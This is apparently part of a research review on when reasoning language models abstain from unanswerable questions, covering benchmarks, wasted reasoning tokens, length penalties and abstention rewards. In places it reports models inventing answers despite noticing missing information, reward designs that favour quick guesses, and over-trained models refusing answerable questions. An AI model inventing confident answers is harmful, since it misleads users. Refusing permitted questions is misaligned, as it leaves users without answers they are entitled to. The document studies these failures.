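Their higher abstention rates are probably partly due to the prompt, which included instructions not to add assumptions and to write "I don't know" if information was missing. Both groups tested R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. It abstained on 37% to 50% of unanswerable questions with this prompt, but on 19% in the tests by Gu and colleagues.

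### Whether more reasoning helps a model abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets and covers many more kinds of question. As well as missing context, it includes false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion and questions nobody can answer.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. Qwen 2.5 32B abstained on 71% of the questions that called for it, while s1.1, a version trained to reason, abstained on 43%. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 66%, while a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning abstained on 46%. The average drop, which they report as 24%, is 24 percentage points, or about a third of the original rate.

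Some of s1.1's drop may come from how Kirichenko and colleagues tested it. They stopped its reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and began its reply with "Final Answer:", which encourages it to answer rather than abstain.

They also varied the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more tokens, the model got more of the answerable questions right. On the unanswerable ones, its abstention rate stayed flat for school problems with the context removed and fell for another set of mathematics problems. The distilled DeepSeek model showed a similar pattern on science and university-level mathematics. On school problems, it usually stopped before 512 tokens, so raising the limit made little difference.

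For o1, they could only change OpenAI's "reasoning effort" setting. Its abstention rates on unanswerable questions were:

| Effort | Science (GPQA) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63% | 96% | 71% |
| Medium | 78% | 95% | 70% |
| High | 60% | 95% | 68% |

High effort was slightly worse than low effort on all three sets, and medium effort helped only on the science questions. So more computation generally didn't help these models abstain, and sometimes made them less likely to.

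These questions contained little to reason about, because Kirichenko and colleagues had removed everything before the final sentence, leaving questions such as "How many bolts in total does it take?" That probably explains why o1 abstained on about 95% of their school problems but only 56% of those from Fan and colleagues, where a single number was missing. Extra reasoning might help when the omission is harder to spot, but the budget tests didn't cover that case.

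One of s1.1's responses shows how reasoning can lead a model away from abstaining. The question was how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down when it was 3 metres above the ground, with four speeds to choose from. The model identified that the ladder's length was missing, and later that the question gave no other speed to work from. It then tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres, worked backwards from the options and kept repeating itself. Its final reply was "6*sqrt(2) B", with no mention of doubt.

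### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

Gu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each response recognised that information was missing, and whether it then abstained. Of every 100 defective questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking identified the problem in 53, but abstained on only 21 of these and answered 32 anyway. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B identified it in 45, abstained on 19 and answered 27.

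The models therefore missed the problem altogether in about half of the questions. Fan and colleagues found far higher rates of suspicion, but they counted a single doubtful paragraph as suspicion, and their school problems were easier to check. Stopping a model as soon as it detects the problem would save tokens only on the questions where it detects one.

Liu and colleagues looked for signs that models recognise a defect in a question without reporting it. They divided the failures into invented answers and responses that reached the token limit without a conclusion. They interrupted the model at intervals during its reasoning and asked for its answer. In more than half of the responses that would have run out of tokens, the model said "I don't know" at least once when interrupted. When asked to explain why the question was unanswerable, it often gave the right reason. But because that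 request reveals that the question is flawed, it tests only whether the model can find the defect once told to look.

They also trained probes to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The probes' accuracy rose steadily as the reasoning went on, exceeding 80% by the end for most models. This is better evidence that the models have the information needed to tell the two apart, but it also suggests that they don't have all of it at the first sign of doubt.

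### How many of the later tokens are waste

Reasoning can't recover a necessary number that is missing from a problem, so a model that has identified the gap should report what is missing and stop. In DeepSeek-R1's responses to Fan and colleagues' school problems, about 96% of the paragraphs came after the first sign that information might be missing. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models identified the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning, so about three-quarters of it came afterwards.

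These shares are upper limits on the wasted tokens, because a model's first doubt can be mistaken. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubt anywhere in the reasoning as an abstention, they caught more of the unanswerable questions but also flagged more answerable ones. A model that gave up at its first doubt would reject some questions it could have answered, so a short check is worthwhile.

A simple instruction can eliminate many of the unnecessary tokens. Gu and colleagues told their models to check first whether the question contained all the necessary information, to say so if it didn't, and otherwise to answer in as few tokens as possible. On defective questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's average response fell from 2,839 tokens to 960, and its abstention rate rose from 21% to 66%. The distilled model's average response fell from 2,606 tokens to 715, and its abstention rate rose from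 19% to 53%. Both models' accuracy on complete questions fell by about 3 percentage points.

They then trained the models to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if they judged it unanswerable. This reduced the averages on defective questions to 694 and 522 tokens, even without a reward for shorter responses, so most of the original tokens were unnecessary. However, accuracy on complete questions fell by about 3 to 5 points.

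### Facts the model doesn't know

A question about an obscure fact has an answer, which the model might recall after more thought or find by searching. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and English. They took eight responses to each question and classed a fact as unknown to a model if fewer than a quarter of them were correct. By that measure, the share of facts unknown to a model ranged from 67% to 93%, depending on the model and the language.

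Of the three models whose reasoning was measured, Gemma-4-12B and gpt-oss-120B reasoned about twice as long over unknown facts as over known ones, while Qwen3.6-35B reasoned about as long over both. In all three, at least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens used on unknown facts came before a wrong answer.

That figure is less striking than it looks, because a fact counts as unknown only if the model nearly always gets it wrong. The grader also never accepted a hedged answer as correct, so some of the answers counted as wrong may have been abstentions.

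Switching reasoning on and off is a better test of whether the tokens were useful. With up to 3,000 tokens of reasoning, Gemma-4-12B reliably got 9.0% of the facts right in Arabic and 11.7% in English, compared with 6.5% and 10.0% without reasoning. The gain, about one fact in 40 in Arabic and one in 60 in English, is small for the number of tokens used. A search would probably do much better, since every question came from a Wikipedia sentence that contained the answer.

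The models could also have stopped much sooner. In three of them, a probe could largely separate known from unknown facts before the model generated any tokens, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.95. The test left out facts that a model sometimes got right, which are the hardest to classify and the most likely to benefit from more reasoning.

Current commercial models differ widely in how readily they abstain on specialised facts. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, all running at high reasoning effort, 194 multiple-choice questions that were based on findings from Arctic research and included an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time. The Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of questions, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%.

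Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for only two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, which each rose by about 11 points. A model that abstains on most questions at high effort presumably does a lot of reasoning before many of those abstentions, and more reasoning is unlikely to supply an obscure field measurement.

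### Hard problems

Extra reasoning helps most on problems that are hard but complete, so a model has to work out whether a question is incomplete or just hard before it stops early.

Even on hard problems, some of the reasoning is unnecessary. Gu and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on 450 problems from Omni-Math, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. Training that rewarded the model for abstaining on questions with missing premises cut its average response from 44,000 tokens to 34,800, and barely changed the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts (86.4% before, 86.9% after). The training reduced how often the model questioned the same point without making progress.

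### What the extra tokens cost

Removing a number from each of Fan and colleagues' school problems added 2,020 tokens to DeepSeek-R1's average response. At the invented price used earlier, $10 per million tokens, the extra tokens cost about 2 cents per question.

Current prices can be far lower than the invented price. PYMNTS reported an input price of $0.20 per million tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna. At that rate, 2,020 tokens would cost 0.04 cents, or about $400 for a million defective questions. This is a lower bound for a model priced like Luna, because providers usually charge several times more for output, which includes the reasoning. An abstention after 44,000 tokens on an olympiad problem would cost at least 0.9 cents at the same rate, and 44 cents at the invented price.

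## What length penalties and token limits teach a model about abstaining

Suppose GRPO trains a model on a question that it answers wrongly four times. A wrong answer scores 0, and a length penalty deducts 0.0001 points per token. The mean score is −0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.056, which gives these advantages:

| Tokens in response | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.05 | +1.34 |
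| 1,000 | −0.10 | +0.45 |
| 1,500 | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| 2,000 | −0.20 | −1.34 |

The longest response loses just a fifth of a point. But the four responses differ only in length, so dividing by the standard deviation turns that small penalty into a strong training signal, as it does with a tiny credit for abstaining. A penalty a hundred times smaller would produce the same advantages.

Training therefore reinforces the 500-token response whatever it contains. If abstentions earn no credit, the model learns to abstain when the shortest response is an abstention and to guess when it is a quick guess. In the second case, an abstention after 2,000 tokens of careful checking gets −1.34.

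This changes if abstaining earns credit relative to a wrong answer. Suppose wrong answers lose a point and the 2,000-token response is an abstention that loses only its token charge. The abstention then has an advantage of +1.73, even though it is the longest response. A small charge matters mostly when responses would otherwise score the same. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the charge's effect would stay small, with advantages between +0.075 and −0.075 in the first group.

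The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that generates queries, explains why length is a poor measure of quality. A response may be short because the request was obvious or because the model guessed, and a long one may contain repetition or a necessary inference. Rewarding an exact length doesn't help either, because the model can reach it by repeating itself.

A length penalty can also do damage if it is too high. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B with a penalty of 0.005 points per token, 50 times the penalty in the example. After 50 training steps, the average response to a GSM8K school problem had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Yet the average reward rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because the reduction in length penalties outweighed the reward lost from fewer correct answers.

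### How long people take over unanswerable questions

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether people spend less effort on unanswerable questions. They recruited 126 native English speakers online and analysed the 83 who passed an attention check. Each participant saw six questions from a set of 24. The set was split evenly between school mathematics and common sense, and half of each kind were unanswerable. Participants pressed a button to indicate whether a question had a definite answer, then typed the answer or explained what was missing.

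Participants recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, although in mathematics they were better at recognising answerable ones. They spent about the same time on both kinds. Answerable mathematics questions took slightly longer, but the 95% interval for the difference reached zero. Participants also took longer when a question was worth more points.

Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that people put at most as much effort into unanswerable questions as into answerable ones. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a study that found no clear difference between the two average times. The times also include typing, and participants had already seen an example of each kind of question.

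The models had a similar advantage, since their prompt warned that information might be missing and told them to stop reasoning as soon as they found a gap. Even so, about three-quarters of their reasoning on unanswerable questions came after they had found one.

### Penalising only the reasoning after the gap

Tsvilodub and colleagues designed a reward that targets this later reasoning. They call it SURE, for sufficiency-aware reasoning efficiency. A second model reads the reasoning sentence by sentence and finds the first one that mentions missing information. If that is sentence k of n, the reward is

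reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer to an answerable question or an abstention on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The paper prints a plus sign before the last term, but that would reward redundant reasoning, and a minus sign fits its description of the method. If the second model finds no mention of missing information in the first 1,000 tokens, the last term is zero.

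Suppose a model notices a gap in sentence 10. If it stops there and abstains, it earns 1. If it continues to sentence 40, it earns 0.625 for abstaining and 0.125 for inventing an answer. But a model that invents an answer without noticing the gap earns 0.5. In a group with no abstentions, responses that overlook the gap therefore get the highest reward. This matters less once a model abstains fairly often, because most groups then contain an abstention that scores higher.

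They compared SURE with two simpler rewards. One scored only whether the response was correct, and the other also deducted 0.0001 points for each token beyond 200. The table shows averages for three models with about 4 billion parameters:

| Training | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable | Change in accuracy, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,432 | 1,183 | – |
| Accuracy only | 1,363 | 1,222 | −1.3 points |
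| Accuracy and length penalty | 202 | 235 | −13.6 points |
| SURE | 662 | 766 | −1.2 points |

Another version of the paper, the source of the 1,261-token figure in the previous section, gives somewhat different averages. On unanswerable questions, the models used 1,261 tokens without training, 1,170 after accuracy-only training, 243 with the length penalty and 591 with SURE. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 2 percentage points after accuracy-only training, 9 with the length penalty and 3 with SURE. In both versions, the length penalty reduced both token use and accuracy the most.

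That loss is surprisingly large for a penalty that could never outweigh correctness. A correct response of 4,096 tokens, the longest allowed, would lose 0.39 points and still score above any wrong answer. But when the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, only length separates their scores, as in the example that opened this section. Training shortened the responses to almost exactly 200 tokens, the length at which the deduction begins.

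### How much abstention each reward taught

The abstract says SURE improved abstention by 12.8% on average, while the results report an improvement of 0.173, or 17.3 percentage points. In the other version, these numbers are 14.7% and 0.175. They differ because the larger number in each version is an average over all three rewards. If the abstract's figure is also in percentage points, the two simpler rewards must have improved abstention by about 19 or 20 points on average, and SURE improved it the least of the three.

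Results on AbstentionBench fit this. For questions with a false premise or no objective answer, the abstention rate was 46% before training, 61% after training with SURE, and 73% after training with either the length penalty or a reward for accuracy alone. For the other unanswerable questions, it rose from 69% to 77% with SURE, 84% with the length penalty and 85% with accuracy alone.

To isolate the effect of the length penalty, it has to be compared with accuracy-only training rather than with the untrained model. Tsvilodub and colleagues give separate results for four models on 500 school problems:

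| Model | Abstained, unanswerable: accuracy only | Length penalty | SURE | Correct, answerable: accuracy only | Length penalty | SURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 69.1% | 71.1% | 79.2% | 75.2% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 71.8% | 66.0% | 61.1% | 73.8% | 73.0% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.8% | 87.2% | 72.6% | 76.8% | 62.8% | 76.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 69.8% | 69.2% | 63.0% | 78.6% | 68.2% | 70.6% |

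Adding the length penalty raised abstention a lot in Qwen, hardly changed it in two other models and lowered it in Nemotron. The penalty reduced the number of correct answers in all four. Most of the improvement in abstention therefore came from rewarding abstention on unanswerable questions, and the penalty mainly reduced token use.

On these problems, Phi was the only model that abstained more after SURE training than after accuracy-only training. The three smaller models got 92–95% of the answerable problems right partway through SURE training, but only 72–76% at the end. Either longer training did considerable harm or the two sets of figures aren't comparable. SURE also needs a second model to read the reasoning, which is partly why training Phi took 356 GPU-hours, compared with 201 with the length penalty.

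The paper also reports that the length penalty made models less flexible. When a prompt stressed the importance of the task, SURE models added 354 tokens on unanswerable questions, while length-penalised models added only 103. But both models' responses grew by about half, so the smaller increase is mostly because the length-penalised responses were shorter to begin with.

### Applying the length term only to failures

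Gu and colleagues' models classify a question as answerable or not before trying to solve it. The reward is adjusted for length only when the model fails, so correct answers and correct abstentions are unaffected. If the model invents an answer to a defective question, the shortest responses gain 0.1 points and the longest lose 0.1. If it fails on a complete question, the longest responses gain and the shortest lose.

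If the question were defective, this rule would give the four wrong answers at the start of this section the same advantages, from +1.34 to −1.34. If the question were complete, the rule would reverse the order. The developer has to know which training questions are defective, which is easy when the developer has deliberately removed the information.

The previous section described training without this length term. Adding it had the following effect:

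| Model | Length term | Abstained, defective | Tokens, defective | Correct, complete | Tokens, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | No | 79.7% | 522 | 87.0% | 1,573 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Yes | 88.5% | 349 | 86.8% | 845 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | No | 67.7% | 694 | 94.9% | 1,658 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Yes | 72.4% | 343 | 93.4% | 810 |

Abstention rose by 9 and 5 percentage points, while the share of complete questions answered correctly fell by no more than 1.5 points. This is the best evidence that pressure to be brief can help a model abstain, though Gu and colleagues trained each model only once per setting, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

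Responses to complete questions also became about half as long, even though the length term never favours short responses to those questions. The model seems to have learned brevity from defective questions and applied it to complete ones, which can also happen with abstention.

### Shorter reasoning without a length reward

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained models to abstain using a single problem, with no reward or length penalty. The problem asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but gives the price per minute only for the time after the first 16 minutes.

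The method uses two copies of the same model. The teacher, which never changes, is told to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it isn't. The student gets no instruction and isn't told that the payphone problem is unanswerable. It writes 32 responses to the problem, and training moves its probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's for the same text. After ten such updates, the student should behave as if it had the instruction.

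Li and Gu average the difference between the copies over each response's tokens, so a response of several thousand tokens counts no more than a short one. They tested three sizes of Qwen3 on 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions in mathematics, history and science:

| Model | Method | Abstained, unanswerable | Correct, answerable | Tokens, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 53.5% | 84.7% | 4,420 |
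| Qwen3-1.7B | Instruction in prompt | 69.6% | 82.6% | 2,133 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Trained on one problem | 64.1% | 83.8% | 2,523 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 47.0% | 90.6% | 4,524 |
| Qwen3-4B | Instruction in prompt | 74.8% | 90.3% | 1,647 |
| Qwen3-4B | Trained on one problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 2,117 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 47.8% | 92.1% | 4,625 |
| Qwen3-8B | Instruction in prompt | 78.7% | 90.0% | 1,563 |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained on one problem | 85.9% | 89.1% | 1,604 |

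Training shortened the reasoning on unanswerable questions by 43% to 65%. The models changed mostly in how often they still answered after identifying a problem with the question. Before training, Qwen3-4B identified the problem in its reasoning on 316 of the 404 unanswerable questions, but answered 43% of those anyway. After training, it identified the problem on 356 and answered 4.5% of those.

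Whether this training is worthwhile depends on how many questions are unanswerable. For Qwen3-4B, it raised correct abstentions on unanswerable questions by 39 points and lowered correct answers on answerable ones by 3.5 points. If fewer than about 8% of questions were unanswerable, the model would lose more correct answers than it gained correct abstentions. The break-even share is about 22% when training is compared with putting the instruction in the prompt.

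The choice of training problem has a surprising effect on the link between abstention and length. These results are for Qwen3-4B:

| Training problem | Abstained, unanswerable | Tokens, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 4,524 |
| Payphone problem, first price missing | 86.1% | 2,117 |
| Payphone problem, first price included | 45.8% | 2,067 |
| Vague requests without mathematics (average of five) | 76.7% | 5,001 |

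A model can learn to reason briefly and to abstain separately. Training on the complete payphone problem shortened the model's reasoning just as much but didn't make it abstain more often. Training on vague requests, such as one to identify an option chosen "under an unstated rule", made it abstain far more often but didn't shorten its reasoning.

The payphone problem also worked best of the seven mathematics problems that Li and Gu had labelled unanswerable and tried on Qwen3-4B, so another choice might work less well. Two of the seven brought almost no improvement, and both can be solved as worded. One asks for the largest angle of a triangle whose angles are in the ratio 1:2:3, which is 90 degrees. These two failures support the idea that the improvement depends on the missing information.

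Too many training updates can make a model overcautious. Qwen3-1.7B's overall accuracy peaked at 80.4% after four updates and fell to 73.1% after ten. The larger models increasingly declined to answer hard but answerable science questions, presumably because not knowing a fact resembles not having been given it.

### Responses cut off at the token limit

A token limit affects abstention through the score for a response that doesn't finish. Tsvilodub and colleagues gave such responses 0 under all three of their rewards, but a score of 0 had a different effect in each:

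| Reward | Finished wrong answer | Cut-off response |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy and length penalty, answer of 1,000 tokens | −0.08 | 0 |
| SURE | between 0 and 0.5 | 0 |

Under SURE, almost any finished response scores higher than a cut-off one, so the model learns to finish. With the accuracy reward, a cut-off response scores no lower than a wrong answer. The length penalty, as described, doesn't apply to cut-off responses, so a response cut off at 4,096 tokens scores higher than a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. In a group with finished wrong answers of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 tokens, the cut-off response would get an advantage of +1.21. The models evidently didn't learn to exploit this, since their responses became very short.

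Gu and colleagues award up to three points, one each for following the required format, for acting consistently with the judgement about whether the question is answerable, and for the result. A cut-off response earns none of them because it doesn't complete the format. Leaving length aside, a response to a complete question scores 3 if it is correct, 2 if it is wrong and 1 if it abstains. A model close to the token limit on a hard but complete problem therefore scores higher by abstaining than by running out of tokens, and higher still by guessing, even if the guess has no chance of being right. This reward teaches a model to abstain when information is missing, but not when the problem is too hard for it.

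Other studies treat a cut-off response as an error and score abstentions higher than errors. This gives the model a reason to abstain when it nears the limit, which may lead it to stop sooner in later responses. It may also learn to decline problems that it could solve with more tokens. Suppose it runs out of tokens in 70% of its attempts at a problem and gets 90% of the rest right. Its chance of answering correctly is 27%, so with an error penalty of 1 and an abstention reward of 0, it should abstain. With a higher limit, it might be right 90% of the time. If a developer trains the model with a low limit and then raises the limit for users, the model may keep declining these problems.

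AbstentionOPSD avoids this because it doesn't score results. Training responses were limited to 8,192 tokens, and a response that reached the limit would still provide thousands of tokens for comparing the student with the teacher. The limit in the tests was about 32,000 tokens, and Li and Gu counted a response as a failure if its reasoning hadn't ended by then.

A moderate length penalty can reduce the number of cut-off responses. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), which trains models to make decisions, about a third of responses hit the 4,096-token limit without a length penalty, and about a tenth did with a penalty that began at 3,072 tokens.

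### Which questions benefit from pressure to be brief

Pressure to save tokens is most useful on questions with a missing premise, if abstaining on them is also rewarded. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that a length penalty can then improve abstention as well as save tokens.

Without credit for abstaining, the effect is less reliable. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave questions whose answers weren't in the accompanying text to models that others had trained to reason more briefly. The table shows the share of these questions that each model recognised as unanswerable. L1 and Thinkless are methods of controlling how much a model reasons, and L1 comes in two versions.

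| Model | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | L1 | 51.0% | 34.6% and 36.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Thinkless | 53.2% | 36.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | L1 | 60.2% | 56.4% and 58.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | L1 | 75.8% | 79.0% and 76.2% |

The smallest models lost about a third of their ability to recognise these questions, while the largest lost none. Size may be the reason, but the models also differ in their earlier training. Zeng and colleagues also tried adding "Be concise." to the prompt, which involves no training. In the three models where they compared this with L1, it changed the rate by less than 2.5 percentage points.

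For obscure facts, however, a penalty on tokens can favour a quick guess over a slower abstention, as in the earlier example of an obscure date. None of these experiments tested such questions separately, so this prediction is based only on calculating the reward.

Pressure to reason briefly mostly does harm on hard problems that do have answers, because it removes reasoning the model needs. In *StartLux-Decision*, a penalty that began at 512 tokens roughly halved the length of the reasoning, but accuracy on decisions that required a lot of computation was 52.9%, compared with 61.7% without a penalty.

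A developer might try to protect hard problems by reducing the length penalty on them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes an Adaptive Length Penalty that does this, estimating a question's difficulty from the share of sampled responses that are correct. This could backfire on defective questions. A model that keeps inventing answers to a defective question has a success rate near zero, so the method would treat the question as very hard and apply the smallest penalty where reasoning is least likely to help. The developer would need to identify defective questions separately, as Gu and colleagues do, and penalise length more on those.

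## What an abstention is worth to the person or system that receives it

In the training experiments, developers chose a score for abstaining and then measured what the model learned. A sensible score depends on what happens after the model says "I don't know". The user may ask an expert, look the answer up, try another model or give up.

Suppose the fallback gives the right answer with probability s and a wrong one with probability e, and using it costs k. If a correct answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one does L points of harm, an abstention is worth

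a = s − eL − k

If there is no fallback, all three terms are zero, so *a* is also zero. Davidov and colleagues also pass abandoned questions to a fallback in their stopping rule, but they take *a* as given.

### A medical question passed to a clinician

Mohamadi and colleagues suggest an error penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for homework help. If the penalty is 100 and there is nobody else to ask, a model should answer only when it is at least 99% sure.

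Now suppose a clinician takes over whenever the model abstains, gets 95% of those questions right and the rest wrong, and costs a tenth of what a correct answer is worth. An abstention is then worth 0.95 − 5 − 0.1 = −4.15 points, and the confidence threshold falls to 95%. It may seem odd that having an expert available should make the model bolder. But the clinician makes mistakes too, and they do the patient just as much harm. If the fallback always gives an answer, the rule simplifies to

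p > s − k/(1 + L)

The model should answer if it is more likely to be right than the clinician, or only slightly less likely, because consulting the clinician has a cost.

The clinician can also abstain. If they answer only the 95% of questions they get right and order further tests for the rest, the model's abstention is worth at least 0.85 and the threshold rises to 99.9%. The abstention reward therefore depends heavily on how the fallback handles questions it is unsure about. The clinician's accuracy should also be measured on the questions the model passes on, which are probably harder than average.

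### A trivia question with no fallback

If someone asks a trivia question and won't look any further, an abstention is worth nothing to them. A wrong answer may do little harm. If it does a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good, guessing is better than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above 20%, so a model that is 30% sure should guess.

An abstention on the same question should score higher if the user would search after reading "I don't know". Suppose a search finds the answer 90% of the time and takes effort worth 0.1 points. The abstention is then worth 0.8 points, and the confidence threshold for answering rises to 84%. A confident guess does more damage here because it stops the user from searching.

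### Code and proofs that a program checks

When a program can check an answer, the system discards a failed attempt and uses the same fallback as it would after an abstention. Let v be the cost of making the attempt and checking it. Attempting the task is then worthwhile when

p > v/(1 − a)

If the fallback is worth 0.8 points and each attempt deducts 0.01, the model should try whenever its chance of success is above 5%. With no fallback, the threshold is 1%. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests language models, also treats such tasks differently from factual questions. It says models should never make up facts, but attempts that might fail can be useful when coding new features.

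The result depends on the quality of the check. Suppose the tests let through a share q of wrong programs, each of which does L points of harm. The threshold becomes

p > (v + q(a + L)) / (1 − a + q(a + L))

If q is 5% and L is 5, the threshold in the example rises from 5% to 61%. A test suite that misses one wrong program in twenty is therefore a poor reason to encourage guessing if the programs it misses do serious harm. A proof checker is much more reliable, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Mohamadi and colleagues note that checking formal proofs can take hours.

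### Passing the question to a less cautious model

The fallback can be another language model. Mohamadi and colleagues arranged their models in a cascade, from the one trained with an error penalty of 10 down through those trained with penalties of 5, 2, 1 and 0. If a model abstains, the system passes the question to the next one; otherwise, it returns that model's answer.

This can work because the cautious models decline problems that others can solve. On one logic puzzle, the model trained without a penalty was right 87.5% of the time, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on every attempt. Across all the puzzles, the cascade got 88.1% right using 2.2 queries on average. The model trained without a penalty got about 84–85% right by itself and 88% with majority voting.

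On MATH, the cascade got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 queries:

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade: penalty 10 only | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 1 |
| Cascade: 10, 5 | 82.6% | 5.4% | 12.0% | 1.34 |
| Cascade: 10, 5, 2 | 86.7% | 6.2% | 7.1% | 1.46 |
| Cascade: 10, 5, 2, 1 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 1.53 |
| Cascade: 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 1.58 |
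| One model, penalty 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 1 |
| One model, penalty 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 1 |
| Majority of 4, penalty 0 | 90.2% | 9.7% | 0.1% | 4 |
| Majority of 16, penalty 0 | 91.1% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 16 |

Each abstention is worth less than the one before. The second model is right on 88% of the problems it answers, the third on 83% and the fourth on 75%. The last model is right on only 32%, so consulting it is worthwhile only if the harm from an error is less than about half the benefit of a correct answer.

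When an error loses one point, each of the first model's abstentions is worth about 0.58 points, because most of the problems it abstains on are eventually answered correctly. When an error loses 10 points, each abstention is worth −1.3 points, so leaving those problems unanswered would be better.

The cascade has little advantage over a single model trained with a penalty of 1. If each error loses a point, the single model scores 81.4 points per 100 problems and the four-model cascade scores 81.7, so a developer would have to run four models instead of one to gain 0.3 points. Voting with 16 samples scores 82.2.

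### Asking the same model again

A system can also respond to an abstention by asking the question again. Responses involve some randomness, so a later attempt may succeed. Mohamadi and colleagues allowed the logic-puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 up to 64 attempts per puzzle. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and wrong answers rose from about 3% to 7%. Ignoring computation, retrying is worthwhile if a wrong answer does less than 3.75 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

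On MATH, with up to 16 attempts, the model trained with a penalty of 1 reached 90.3% accuracy with an average of 1.43 queries. It was slightly more accurate than the five-model cascade and used fewer queries, with only one model to run.

The reasons the models gave for abstaining on the puzzles suggest why another attempt can help. In a sample of 44 abstentions, the models mentioned effort or time in 59%, as in "This is taking too long", and said the puzzle was too hard in 23%. The prompt told them to abstain if they couldn't finish within 4,000 tokens, so many of these abstentions probably reflected an unproductive line of reasoning, and a different line might reach the solution sooner.

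Repeating a question is much riskier when the model lacks the fact. Suppose it abstains 90% of the time when asked for an unknown birthday and makes up a date the other 10%. If a program asks up to 16 times and stops at the first answer, it will get a made-up date 81% of the time, which undoes most of the effect of training the model to abstain.

### Whether fewer queries mean fewer tokens

Mohamadi and colleagues count queries rather than tokens. Fewer queries don't necessarily mean fewer tokens, because the problems that reach the later models are the hard ones, which usually take more reasoning.

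Their limit of 4,096 tokens per response means that the MATH cascade, at 1.58 queries per problem, generates at most about 6,500 tokens per problem on average. Voting with 16 samples could use fewer tokens than the cascade only if its responses averaged less than about 400 tokens, which is unlikely for competition mathematics. Voting with four samples gets 90.2% of problems right, slightly more than the cascade, but it is less clear that it uses more tokens. We can be sure that it does only if its responses average more than about 1,600 tokens.

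Differences in response length could reduce the cascade's saving. Suppose, for illustration, that each query takes 1,000 tokens on problems the first model answers and 3,000 on the rest. The cascade would use about 3,400 tokens per problem and 16-sample voting about 27,000, so the saving would be eightfold in tokens, compared with tenfold in queries. Voting can also run all its queries at once, whereas a cascade has to wait for each model to abstain before querying the next.

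The four-model cascade costs much less than voting, but whether it is worth its cost depends on the value of a correct answer. It scores 0.003 points higher than the single model trained with a penalty of 1. If every query takes 2,000 tokens at the report's invented price of $10 per million, it also costs 1.1 cents more per problem. If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the cascade is worth the extra cost only when a correct answer is worth more than about $3.30. For 16-sample voting, a correct answer must be worth more than about $37.

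### How people respond to "I don't know"

A person can ignore good advice or believe a false answer, so the value of an abstention also depends on how people react. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people in the United States each rate 18 replies to general questions. None, two or four of the replies were refusals, depending on the group, and the rest were split evenly between correct and deliberately false answers.

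People were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals, although they rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones on a five-point scale. Satisfaction fell about twice as much from a false answer to a refusal as it did from a correct answer to a false one. If a developer used these satisfaction ratings as the reward, even an answer certain to be false would score higher than an abstention. Nahar and colleagues warn that training on human preferences could therefore teach models to guess.

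But these ratings are a poor measure of what an abstention is worth, because participants rated each reply as they read it, had no decision to make and suffered no harm from believing a false answer. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an AI persona made up answers to 52% of unanswerable questions, and users accepted more than half of those answers.

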